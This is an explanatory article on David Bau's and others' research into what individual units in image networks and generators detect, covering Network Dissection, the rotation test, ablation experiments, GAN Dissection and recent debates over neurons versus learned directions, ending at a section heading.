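# David Bau and unit-level interpretation: Network Dissection, GAN Dissection, MILAN and MAIA

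## Background: hidden units, concepts and the people behind this research

Unit-level interpretation is the study of what each small internal part of a trained artificial neural network responds to and what it contributes to the output. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University in Boston, developed much of it for image networks while he was at MIT. The work grew out of the unexpected observation that networks that had learned to tell bedrooms from kitchens, with no labels for furniture, contained parts that responded to beds and lamps. Researchers have disagreed since 2013 about how much such parts explain about a network.

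### What a unit computes

A computer stores a colour image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional network processes that grid in layers. Each unit in the first layer has a small square of weights called a filter. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the corresponding weight and adds up the products. In most such networks, a negative total becomes zero. The network then moves the filter to the next patch and repeats the calculation. The results form a grid called the unit's activation map, with one value for each position in the image. High values mark the places where the image resembles the pattern in the filter, such as an edge at a certain slant.

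A unit here means a whole channel, one filter together with its map. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's stack of maps as its input, so later units can respond to patterns made of simpler patterns.

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that much of this research used, has 96 units in its first layer, each with a map of 55 by 55 values, and 256 units in its fifth, each with a map of 13 by 13 (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*). Two fully connected layers of 4,096 units each come next. A fully connected unit takes input from the entire layer below, so it outputs a single number and has no map. The final layer turns these numbers into a score for each category.

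Engineers train the network by showing it labelled images, measuring the error in its final answer, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce that error, millions of times over. The hidden units lie between the input and the output, and engineers don't specify what they should respond to, so whatever they respond to is a by-product of this training.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) makes images with a generator, which starts from random numbers and produces larger grids layer by layer until the last one is the image. A second network learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to make images that the second network classifies as real. The generator's hidden units also have activation maps, but these exist before the image does. A classifier unit's activity at the top left is a response to something in that part of the photograph, whereas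 a generator unit's activity there can only influence what later layers draw. This makes generators convenient for testing causes, because a researcher can change a unit and look at the resulting image.

### Two views of a single unit

The values of all 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer at one position form a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of the units. A single unit is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

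One view is that training aligns concepts with the axes, so that a single unit represents something people can name, such as an object, part, material or colour. The other is that concepts lie along arbitrary directions and the axes have no special standing. In a talk at Oxford, Bau (2021) compared this disagreement to an old debate in neuroscience between the "neuron doctrine", which holds that a neuron carries a meaningful signal by itself, and population coding, which holds that only the joint activity of many neurons does. The debate is hard to settle in a brain because nobody can monitor every neuron, but anyone can monitor every unit in an artificial network.

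Bau (2026) pointed out in a February class that each neuron takes a weighted sum of other neurons as its input. If later layers can only get information through weighted sums, then useful information is probably stored where a weighted sum can reach it. The sum can include more than one neuron, which is a good reason to take arbitrary directions seriously.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave early evidence for the second view in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that activated it most. These are the images *x* that maximise ⟨φ(*x*), *e*ᵢ⟩, where φ(*x*) is the list of activations in a layer and *e*ᵢ is a list with a one in position *i* and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e*ᵢ with a random list of weights *v* and collected the top images again, both for a network that reads handwritten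 digits and for AlexNet. In the digit network, the top images for some units had a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random *v* had a loop at the lower left. They concluded that there was "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations", and that the meaning lay in the space of activations as a whole.

The evidence for this strong claim was thin. Szegedy and colleagues compared rows of images by eye, without scoring how coherent each row was or using outside raters. Themes are also easy to find in handwritten digits, since there are only ten digits and any ten similar-looking examples will share some stroke. And top images cover only the extreme end of a unit's range, as the authors acknowledged.

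For a 2015 conference paper, Zhou and colleagues trained two networks with AlexNet's architecture, one on 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 object categories and the other on 2.4 million pictures in 205 scene categories. A scene such as a bedroom consists largely of nameable objects, so an observer would know what to look for if the scene network had learned to recognise objects as a step towards recognising rooms. The first sign that it had came when the researchers deleted parts of photographs for as long as the network still identified the scene correctly. The bed remained in 87% of the stripped-down bedrooms.

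For each unit, they then took the images that activated it most, covered each image with a small patch at about 5,000 positions in turn, and recorded how much the activation changed. This located the part of the image that most affected the activation. In the last convolutional layer, after a pooling step that shrinks the maps, a unit could in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, but in practice the square was about 72 pixels wide. Crowd workers saw 60 of these top regions per unit, typed a name for what the regions had in common, and marked the ones that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the regions fitted the name.

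In that last layer of the scene network, fifteen units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each a different type of lamp. No one had given the network labels for these objects. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54). But 115 of the 256 units detected no object, and Zhou and colleagues allowed that the network might also use textures or parts to recognize scenes.

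The two papers contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because Zhou and colleagues never tested random directions. Their workers might have named those just as readily as single units. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took Szegedy and colleagues' claim as the default assumption and compared single units with random directions. The comparison favoured single units.

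### Three concepts in two units

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in a well-known image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemanticity as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts than it has units by spreading them over overlapping directions. For example, suppose that a layer with two units produces the activations (1, 0) for a tree, (0, 1) for a door and (1, 1) for a bed. Both units are then polysemantic, because unit 1 responds to trees and beds, and unit 2 responds to doors and beds. A later layer can still separate all three concepts. The first activation minus the second is 1 for a tree, 0 for a bed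 and −1 for a door, and the sum of the two exceeds 1.5 only for a bed.

The arrangement fails when a tree and a door appear in the same place, because together they produce (1, 1), the same as a bed. It is therefore useful only if the concepts rarely occur together. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey that Bau co-wrote, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) explain more generally that a layer of *n* units can hold far more than *n* concepts as directions, provided that any one input activates only a few of those concepts.

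If superposition is real, a researcher needs some way to recover the hidden directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features out of a large set. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, on which Bau is also an author, write the activations *x* as

*x* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + ε

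Each *v* is a vector of length one, each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input, *b* is a constant, and ε is the part the features don't capture. Training penalises both the size of ε and the sum of the *f* values, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero.

In the toy layer, the autoencoder could represent a bed as a tree plus a door, with a total strength of 2. A separate feature along the diagonal represents the bed with a strength of about 1.41, so the penalty is lower when the bed has its own feature. The autoencoder would also represent a real tree next to a real door as a bed, because it cannot recover a distinction that the layer has lost. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as activation dimensions, and the leftover ε still accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

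A researcher can examine every unit in a network, but there are infinitely many directions, and finding the useful ones means training another model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Mueller and colleagues warn that this extra training introduces confounds. A sparse autoencoder's features, for example, depend partly on the network and partly on how the autoencoder was trained.

### Who did what

Bau came to this research after writing a textbook on numerical linear algebra with Nick Trefethen and working as an engineer at Microsoft and Google. In *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, on his website, he traces Network Dissection to Bolei Zhou's "surprising 2014 finding" about scene networks. Bau and Zhou contributed equally to the 2017 paper, which automatically matched units to a large set of labelled images. Their co-authors were Aditya Khosla, Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba.

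*GAN Dissection* (2019), by Bau, Jun-Yan Zhu and five others, applied the method to generators and switched their units off and on. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), by Bau, Zhu and four colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), covered both classifiers and generators and measured the effect of removing units in each.

Evan Hernandez was the first author of the 2022 paper on MILAN, a system that describes units in plain language, and Bau was the third of six, according to Bau's *Publications* list. Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann led MAIA (2024), an AI agent that runs experiments on units. Bau is not among its authors, though it is often attributed to him too. The mistake is easy to make because both leads had worked with him in 2023 on FIND, a benchmark for automated descriptions.

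### From units to directions

The PNAS paper *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* presents unit-by-unit analysis as a source of insight into a network. But it notes that the method depends on interpretable units emerging during training, and describes how to train networks with more of these units as an open problem.

Bau's group has since turned largely to language models and to models that make images from text, and it now studies things larger than a single unit. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and colleagues changed a small set of weights in a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In 2024 Eric Todd and colleagues in the group found that a few attention heads, components that carry information from one word position to another, transport a vector that encodes the task. A 2026 paper from the group describes heads that encode the condition in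 a request, such as being a fruit when the request is to find the fruit in a list. Introducing a 2024 study of how language models link a person to facts such as the instrument that person plays, Bau asks what the right level of abstraction is for understanding a huge network.

In a paper Bau co-authored, Marks and colleagues write that neurons in language models "are rarely interpretable". They studied how a small model, Pythia-70M, chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 nodes in their circuits of autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because some of those nodes were error terms (the ε above). Each error term combines many dimensions, and Marks and colleagues caution that it can't be fairly compared with one neuron. Crowd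 workers did rate the features as clearly easier to interpret than neurons. These results come from a language model, so they don't show whether neurons are interpretable in a convolutional network trained on scenes.

Bau (2025) listed three aims for his laboratory in *In Defense of Curiosity*: to detect gaps between what a model outputs and what it represents inside, to extend human understanding, and to find out what thinking is. None of the papers he named for these aims is about single units in image networks.

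Bau has not disowned the earlier work. In an interview with Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, he said that in some network architectures many individual neurons are meaningful and have causal effects, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. He said most of the field now thinks in terms of vector spaces, but played down the gap between the two views because one extra layer can turn any direction into a neuron. Somebody must first find the direction, so the choice between studying neurons and studying directions still matters. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a critical open question, because if a network stores its information along directions that do not match its neurons, studying the neurons one by one will explain little.

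## Comparing units with labelled images: Network Dissection

Zhou and colleagues' 2014 study relied on crowd workers to name every unit, which takes too long for large networks. Bau and colleagues instead used a set of images in which the position of each concept was already known. Their method, Network Dissection, labels a unit "tree" if the image regions where it is most active match trees better than any other concept in the set.

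### From an activation map to a label

Bau and colleagues built the image set, Broden, by merging five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours and several hundred kinds of object and scene. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels at once, so a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled as cat, leg and black.

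To label a unit, Network Dissection runs every Broden image through the trained network and records the unit's activation maps. It then sets the unit's threshold at the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large values has no advantage. The threshold is strict enough that a unit in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5), where each map has 169 positions, exceeds it at less than one position per image on average.

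The maps are much coarser than the labels, so the computer enlarges each map by interpolating between neighbouring values. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold form the unit's mask. The score for unit *k* and concept *c* is the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's mask *M* and the concept's labelled region *L*:

IoU(*k*, *c*) = Σ |*M*ₖ ∩ *L*꜀| / Σ |*M*ₖ ∪ *L*꜀|

Both sums run over all images that have labels of the concept's type, so a photograph with only texture labels does not count against a tree unit.

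Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels across these images, trees cover 2,000 pixels, and 300 pixels belong to both regions. The union is 1,000 + 2,000 − 300 = 2,700 pixels, so the IoU is 300/2,700, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest score. They then count the distinct concepts that a layer's units detect, so six lamp detectors add only one to the total.

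### How demanding the score is

An IoU of 0.04 is a low threshold. If the unit's mask and the concept's region are the same size and share a fraction *p* of their area, the IoU is *p*/(2 − *p*), which reaches 0.04 when *p* is about 8%. A "tree detector" could therefore have about 92% of its active area outside the trees.

An IoU of 0.04 is still far more than one would expect by chance. A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels and is unrelated to trees would cover about 0.5% of the tree pixels. If the trees also cover 0.5% of all pixels, the IoU is about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. This comparison slightly favours the method, because each unit has more than a thousand concepts to match and only the best match counts. But an AlexNet with random weights had the fewest detectors of the networks Bau and colleagues compared, so chance can't explain most of the matches.

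Many detectors score well above the 0.04 cut-off. In the ResNet-152 network, the best unit for trains reached 0.29 and the best for dogs 0.22. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

The activation threshold matters more, because it affects which label a unit gets. Eleven colours share all the pixels in Broden, so an average colour covers about 9% of them. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can't score more than about 0.055 for such a colour, even if every active pixel has it. Concepts that cover few pixels aren't limited in this way. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried looser thresholds in the extended journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and more units matched colours and textures. One unit's label changed from paintings to brown, and another's from horses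 to brown. The label therefore describes a unit's strongest activations and may not fit the rest of its range. The 2020 PNAS paper revised the scoring.

### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues checked the labels for an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw 15 images for each unit with the most active regions highlighted. They judged whether a phrase described most of these regions. Each phrase came from either Network Dissection or people who had described the same units for the 2014 study, and the raters did not know which.

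At conv5, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. At conv1, the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the method's low score at conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures fit only a minority of the simple patterns that early units respond to. Even at conv5, the raters accepted 39% of the method's texture labels, against 96% of the human ones. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the method's labels than of the human descriptions (86% against 81%).

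These percentages exclude units that people could not interpret. At conv5, this left 194 of the 256 units, so the method found an acceptable label for about 138, a little over half the layer. The check also covered only the regions where each unit was most active.

### Which networks have more detectors

In the 2017 conference paper, ResNet-152 had the most distinct detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This count favours networks with many units, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the journal version. VGG came first when they divided the number of distinct detectors by the number of units.

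Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on objects. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One of these, trained to add colour to grey photographs, had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input never contained colour.

When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's conv5 layer from 256 units to 768, many more detectors appeared. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly change the number of distinct concepts detected. They suggest that AlexNet may have reached its limit in separating concepts, or that recognising scenes does not require more concepts.

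Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training to a common mean and spread, instead reduced the number of detectors considerably, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without it. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, so that concepts no longer line up with units. They based this guess on an experiment in which they rotated the axes themselves.

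### The rotation test

Bau and colleagues multiplied the list of 256 activations at each position in conv5 by a random rotation matrix *Q*. The result is another list of 256 numbers, each a weighted sum of all the original ones.

A rotation loses no information, because multiplying by the transpose of *Q* reverses it. If *f*(*x*) is the original list and *g* is the rest of the network, then

*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q* *f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

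A network that receives the rotated list and first reverses the rotation gives exactly the same answers as before. Bau and colleagues ran Network Dissection on the rotated units and found 80% fewer distinct detectors. When they rotated the axes partway, the number of detectors fell gradually as the rotation increased.

This is hard to reconcile with the view Szegedy and colleagues put forward in 2013, that all directions are equally meaningful. If that were true, a rotation would change which concepts the axes matched, but the number of matches should stay about the same.

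The drop makes sense if concepts line up with units. A random direction in a 256-dimensional space typically has a weight of about 1/16 on each unit, so a rotated unit contains about a sixteenth of the tree unit's activation, mixed with contributions from 255 others. Training also plausibly favours the original axes, because networks like AlexNet set negative values to zero separately for each unit and so treat units differently from other directions.

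The test also helps to explain why Szegedy and colleagues, who judged top images by eye, saw no difference. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues give an example of a rotated unit that detects heads. Its top images look highly consistent, but its IoU over all of Broden is lower than that of the original head unit.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on a scene network and an object network. Detectors became much rarer in both, and the scene network, which had more of them to begin with, lost more. To test whether a network could learn from rotated units without anyone reversing the rotation, they also froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones, so rotation made the units much harder to label but barely affected how useful they were.

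However, the experiment compares units only with random directions. A carefully chosen set of directions might match far more concepts than the units do, and a random rotation would almost never produce that set.

The test also does not show that each unit has one meaning, since the method keeps only the best label. One GoogLeNet unit labelled "airplane", with an IoU of 0.14, was active on white ellipsoids as well as jets. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a later study of how well people can interpret image models, criticises Network Dissection for considering only single neurons and only the concepts in Broden. It also reports that matching a labelled concept and being interpretable to people do not always go together.

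### Combinations of units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for better directions by learning them from Broden's labels. For each of 682 concepts, they learned a weight for every unit in a layer so that the weighted sum marked the concept's pixels as accurately as possible. They compared the weighted sum with the best single unit for the same concept, using images not used to choose either.

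At conv5 of an AlexNet trained on objects, the combination did at least as well as the best unit for 75.7% of the concepts, compared with 91.6% at conv1. When the task was only to decide whether an image contained the concept, without locating it, the figure at conv5 was 88.1%. Most of the failures involved concepts with few training examples or very small objects.

Some advantage was inevitable, because a single unit is itself one of the possible combinations, so the size of the gain is more informative. Combinations improved performance by a factor of about two to four in networks trained with human labels, and five to six in those trained without them. They didn't need the whole layer. For marking pixels, performance peaked with the top 8 units for materials and parts and 16 for objects, although colours needed 128.

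Fong and Vedaldi also found that the best unit for a concept often missed it altogether in individual images. In many images that contained a dog, the best dog unit never exceeded its threshold on the dog, which gave an IoU of zero. Network Dissection adds up pixels over the whole data set, so a unit can count as a detector if it overlaps well with the concept in only some of the images. People usually look at the images with the strongest activations, which don't show these failures.

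Some units also responded to more than one concept. One conv5 unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi counted how many concepts each unit matched better than any other unit did, and for some units the count was more than 20. This is weaker evidence of multiple meanings than it seems, because conv5 has only 256 units for 682 concepts, so some units had to be the best match for several concepts even if they matched them poorly.

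Fong and Vedaldi's results are compatible with the rotation test. For 82% of the concepts at conv5, units with a higher IoU also tended to get a larger weight in the combination. So single units contain much more information about nameable concepts than random directions do, but a small group of units usually contains more. Net2Vec can't show whether the network uses these combinations, because their training procedure finds information that is available in a layer, and later layers may ignore it.

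### Recent evidence from image networks

Unlike Net2Vec, sparse autoencoders find directions without labelled examples. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) say the evidence is inconclusive on how interpretable these features are. They cite three studies as showing that the features are easier to interpret than neurons, but all three concern models of text or proteins. Other researchers have found the features unstable.

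Chiaburu and colleagues tested autoencoder features in image models. A language model read captions of small image patches, along with the feature's activation on each patch, and wrote a description of the feature. A language model then used the description to predict the feature's activations on other images. The accuracy of these predictions did not correlate with the standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, which also did not correlate with each other. A comparison between features and units could therefore give different results depending on the measure.

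The strongest recent claim for single neurons comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Almost no neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, which helped persuade many researchers, including him, that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

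He now thinks the main causes were flaws in the architecture and weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In a small network, one neuron might cover many kinds of car, while in a large one several neurons would each cover a specific kind. Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will combine unrelated concepts, but he did not see this.

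Cammarata also thinks the well-known neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is detecting a V shape they share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). If he is right, the neuron has a single meaning, but Network Dissection could find it only if the image set had a label for that shape. Whether a unit looks polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts are labelled.

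Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford University told reporters it was little more than a hunch. The InceptionV1 result does fit the rotation test, since both suggest that training can align concepts with units. It also doesn't conflict with Fong and Vedaldi's findings, because a neuron can be easy to understand and still detect a concept less reliably than a group of neurons. The batch normalisation result shows that not every improvement in training makes units clearer.

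### Recent evidence from language models

Most of the other new evidence comes from language models, whose neurons respond to text, so it bears on image networks only by analogy. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function if one treats positive and negative activations separately. He warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

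In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a related model that sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those sub-networks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

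*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), extended the test to 23 language models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Nobody could read that many neurons to explain one word, even if each had a clear meaning. In two models with sub-networks, inneratom-ai also found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorted tokens beforehand, though this check did not include the model from the companion paper.

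There is also a theoretical case for clear neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition in both the neurons and the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, would cause too much interference. Language models probably use it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater.

Network Dissection examines only what activates a unit. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons in language models contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs alone, but it makes the same contribution to the output in both cases.

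In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have more than one meaning, because it could contribute different concepts on different occasions, for instance when its activation changes sign. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

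In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared single neurons with tools that require training. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as single units in image networks usually did worse than learned combinations of units. But when used to change a model's behaviour, the neurons worked about as well as the trained methods.

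## Switching units off and on: image classifiers and GAN Dissection

A unit's activations can closely match the trees in an image and still have no effect on the network's answer, because later layers may not use its output. Ablation tests for an effect directly by forcing the unit to output zero and measuring what changes. In the first results, the units that are easiest to interpret did not seem especially important to the network's answers.

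### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average for all other classes. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

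In three image classifiers, removing the more selective units generally did no more damage than removing others. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this effect came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The correlation was only 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object categories, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

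Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on highly selective units "may be misleading". They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, so the result might not extend to units that respond to a feature such as wheels.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a reply that Bau co-wrote, confirmed the finding but objected to measuring damage by overall accuracy. One conv5 unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 scene classes responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers the average by just 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and for more than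 half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

These figures describe the worst-hit class for each unit, and the worst of 365 noisy measurements will always look fairly bad. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, as in the rotation test on labels, then set one rotated coordinate to zero and reversed the rotation. The worst-hit class usually lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit, even though it was again the worst of 365. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

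However, the more selective a unit was, the greater the damage to its worst-hit class. A unit's IoU with a labelled concept was a weaker predictor of this damage, probably because a concept such as a bed helps with several classes. Still, a simple model that used only a unit's match with each concept correctly predicted the worst-hit class for 38.7% of units in networks it was not trained on.

### Can a network do without them?

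Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised two objections to single-unit ablation. First, if several units carry the same information, removing one has little effect even when the information is essential. Second, ablation removes a unit after the network has learned to work with it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit.

They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In one network, penalising selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. In another, it reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, and lowered accuracy by only about two points. The selectivity had not simply moved to other directions in the layer. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

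Class-selective units are therefore not necessary for good accuracy. Zhou and colleagues had also seen signs of this, since batch normalisation made individual units less important to particular classes but left accuracy about the same. But a network that could have been accurate without a bed unit may still use the one it has, and the youth hostel result shows that AlexNet uses its bed unit.

The objection about redundancy has some support. For each unit they studied, Chen, Ding and colleagues generated an image that activated it strongly, then counted how many other units in the layer responded even more strongly. *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* (2019) reports that selective units in a small CIFAR-10 network had more potential substitutes than unselective ones, which would explain why removing them did little harm. The pattern disappeared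 in a larger network trained on ImageNet. One way around redundancy is to remove many units together. Amjad and colleagues did this, and according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), their results suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

Bau's group removed multiple units at once from an image classifier in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (PNAS, 2020). The classifier was a VGG-16 trained on 365 types of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer.

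The researchers first labelled the units with a revised version of Network Dissection. They replaced the human labels in Broden with those of a segmentation network, which can assign concepts to the pixels of any image. The new labels cover more images but are less reliable, since the segmentation network's average IoU with human labels is 23.4% for objects. The researchers also counted the top 1% of activations as high, instead of the top 0.5%. The units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

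Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and some pictures in those classes contain no airplanes. The researchers checked the airplane label on ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen. A threshold on the unit's highest activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

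They then removed each of the 512 units in turn and ranked them by how much each removal reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows what happened when they removed units in groups. The middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with both weighted equally, so a network that never labels an image "ski resort" would score 50%.

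| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes behaved similarly. On average over all 365, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the losses on different images, so the choice of units can't have inflated the result. Newer classifiers show a similar concentration. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025), removing the parts of a vision transformer linked to a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random parts.

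The ski resort experiment is better evidence that a class depends on few units than that those units' labels are accurate. The researchers chose the 20 units by their effect on accuracy, so some may have had poor labels. Other evidence supports the labels. Units that were important to many classes matched concepts better than units important to one class or none.

The other result comes from adversarial attacks, which change an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the network's answer. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas where the picture had none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one.

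### From labels to objects in a generator

Ablating units in a generator changes the picture it produces instead of a score. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied Progressive GANs, each trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms.

Bau and colleagues treated the generator as two steps. The first turns random numbers into a stack of activation maps *r*, and the second, *f*, turns those maps into an image *x*. A segmentation network marks the pixels *s*꜀(*x*) that show a concept *c*. They computed IoU as in Network Dissection, but on generated images. For each unit and concept, they chose the activation threshold that was most informative about the concept.

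One unit in a dining room generator matched tables of many shapes and materials, with an IoU of 0.34. In a living room generator, people agreed on a word for 201 of the 512 units in one layer. The method gave 154 of these a confident label, and raters accepted 149 of the labels. It failed on some units because the segmentation network had no label for what they drew, such as the white bars that one unit consistently drew at the top and bottom of the picture.

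A match does not prove that the unit causes the object, so the researchers made two altered versions of each image. For ablation, they set a group of units *U* to zero. For insertion, they set the same units to *k*, their average activation in places where the object normally appears. All other activations stayed the same:

*x*ₐ = *f*(0, other activations)

*x*ᵢ = *f*(*k*, other activations)

The average causal effect is the difference in how much of the object the two versions contain, averaged over many images and positions:

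δ(*U* → *c*) = E[*s*꜀(*x*ᵢ)] − E[*s*꜀(*x*ₐ)]

To compare rare objects with common ones, GAN Dissection divided the difference between an object's share of the image after insertion and after ablation by its usual share. If doors usually cover 2% of the pixels, but 5% after insertion and 1% after ablation, the effect is (5 − 1)/2 = 2.

Most objects depended on more than one unit, and there are over 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512. The researchers therefore gave every unit a weight α between 0 and 1 that says how far to alter it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by 1 − α, and partial insertion replaces it with α*k* + (1 − α)*r*. Because the image changes smoothly with the weights, the computer can improve them a little at a time. It searches for the weights that minimise

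−δ + λ‖α‖

where the second term is a penalty that keeps the weights small and λ sets its strength. The search starts with weights proportional to each unit's IoU, and at the end the researchers keep the 20 units with the largest weights. These sets removed more trees than sets chosen by IoU alone, so the units that match an object best are not always those that do most to produce it.

### Removing faults, furniture and trees

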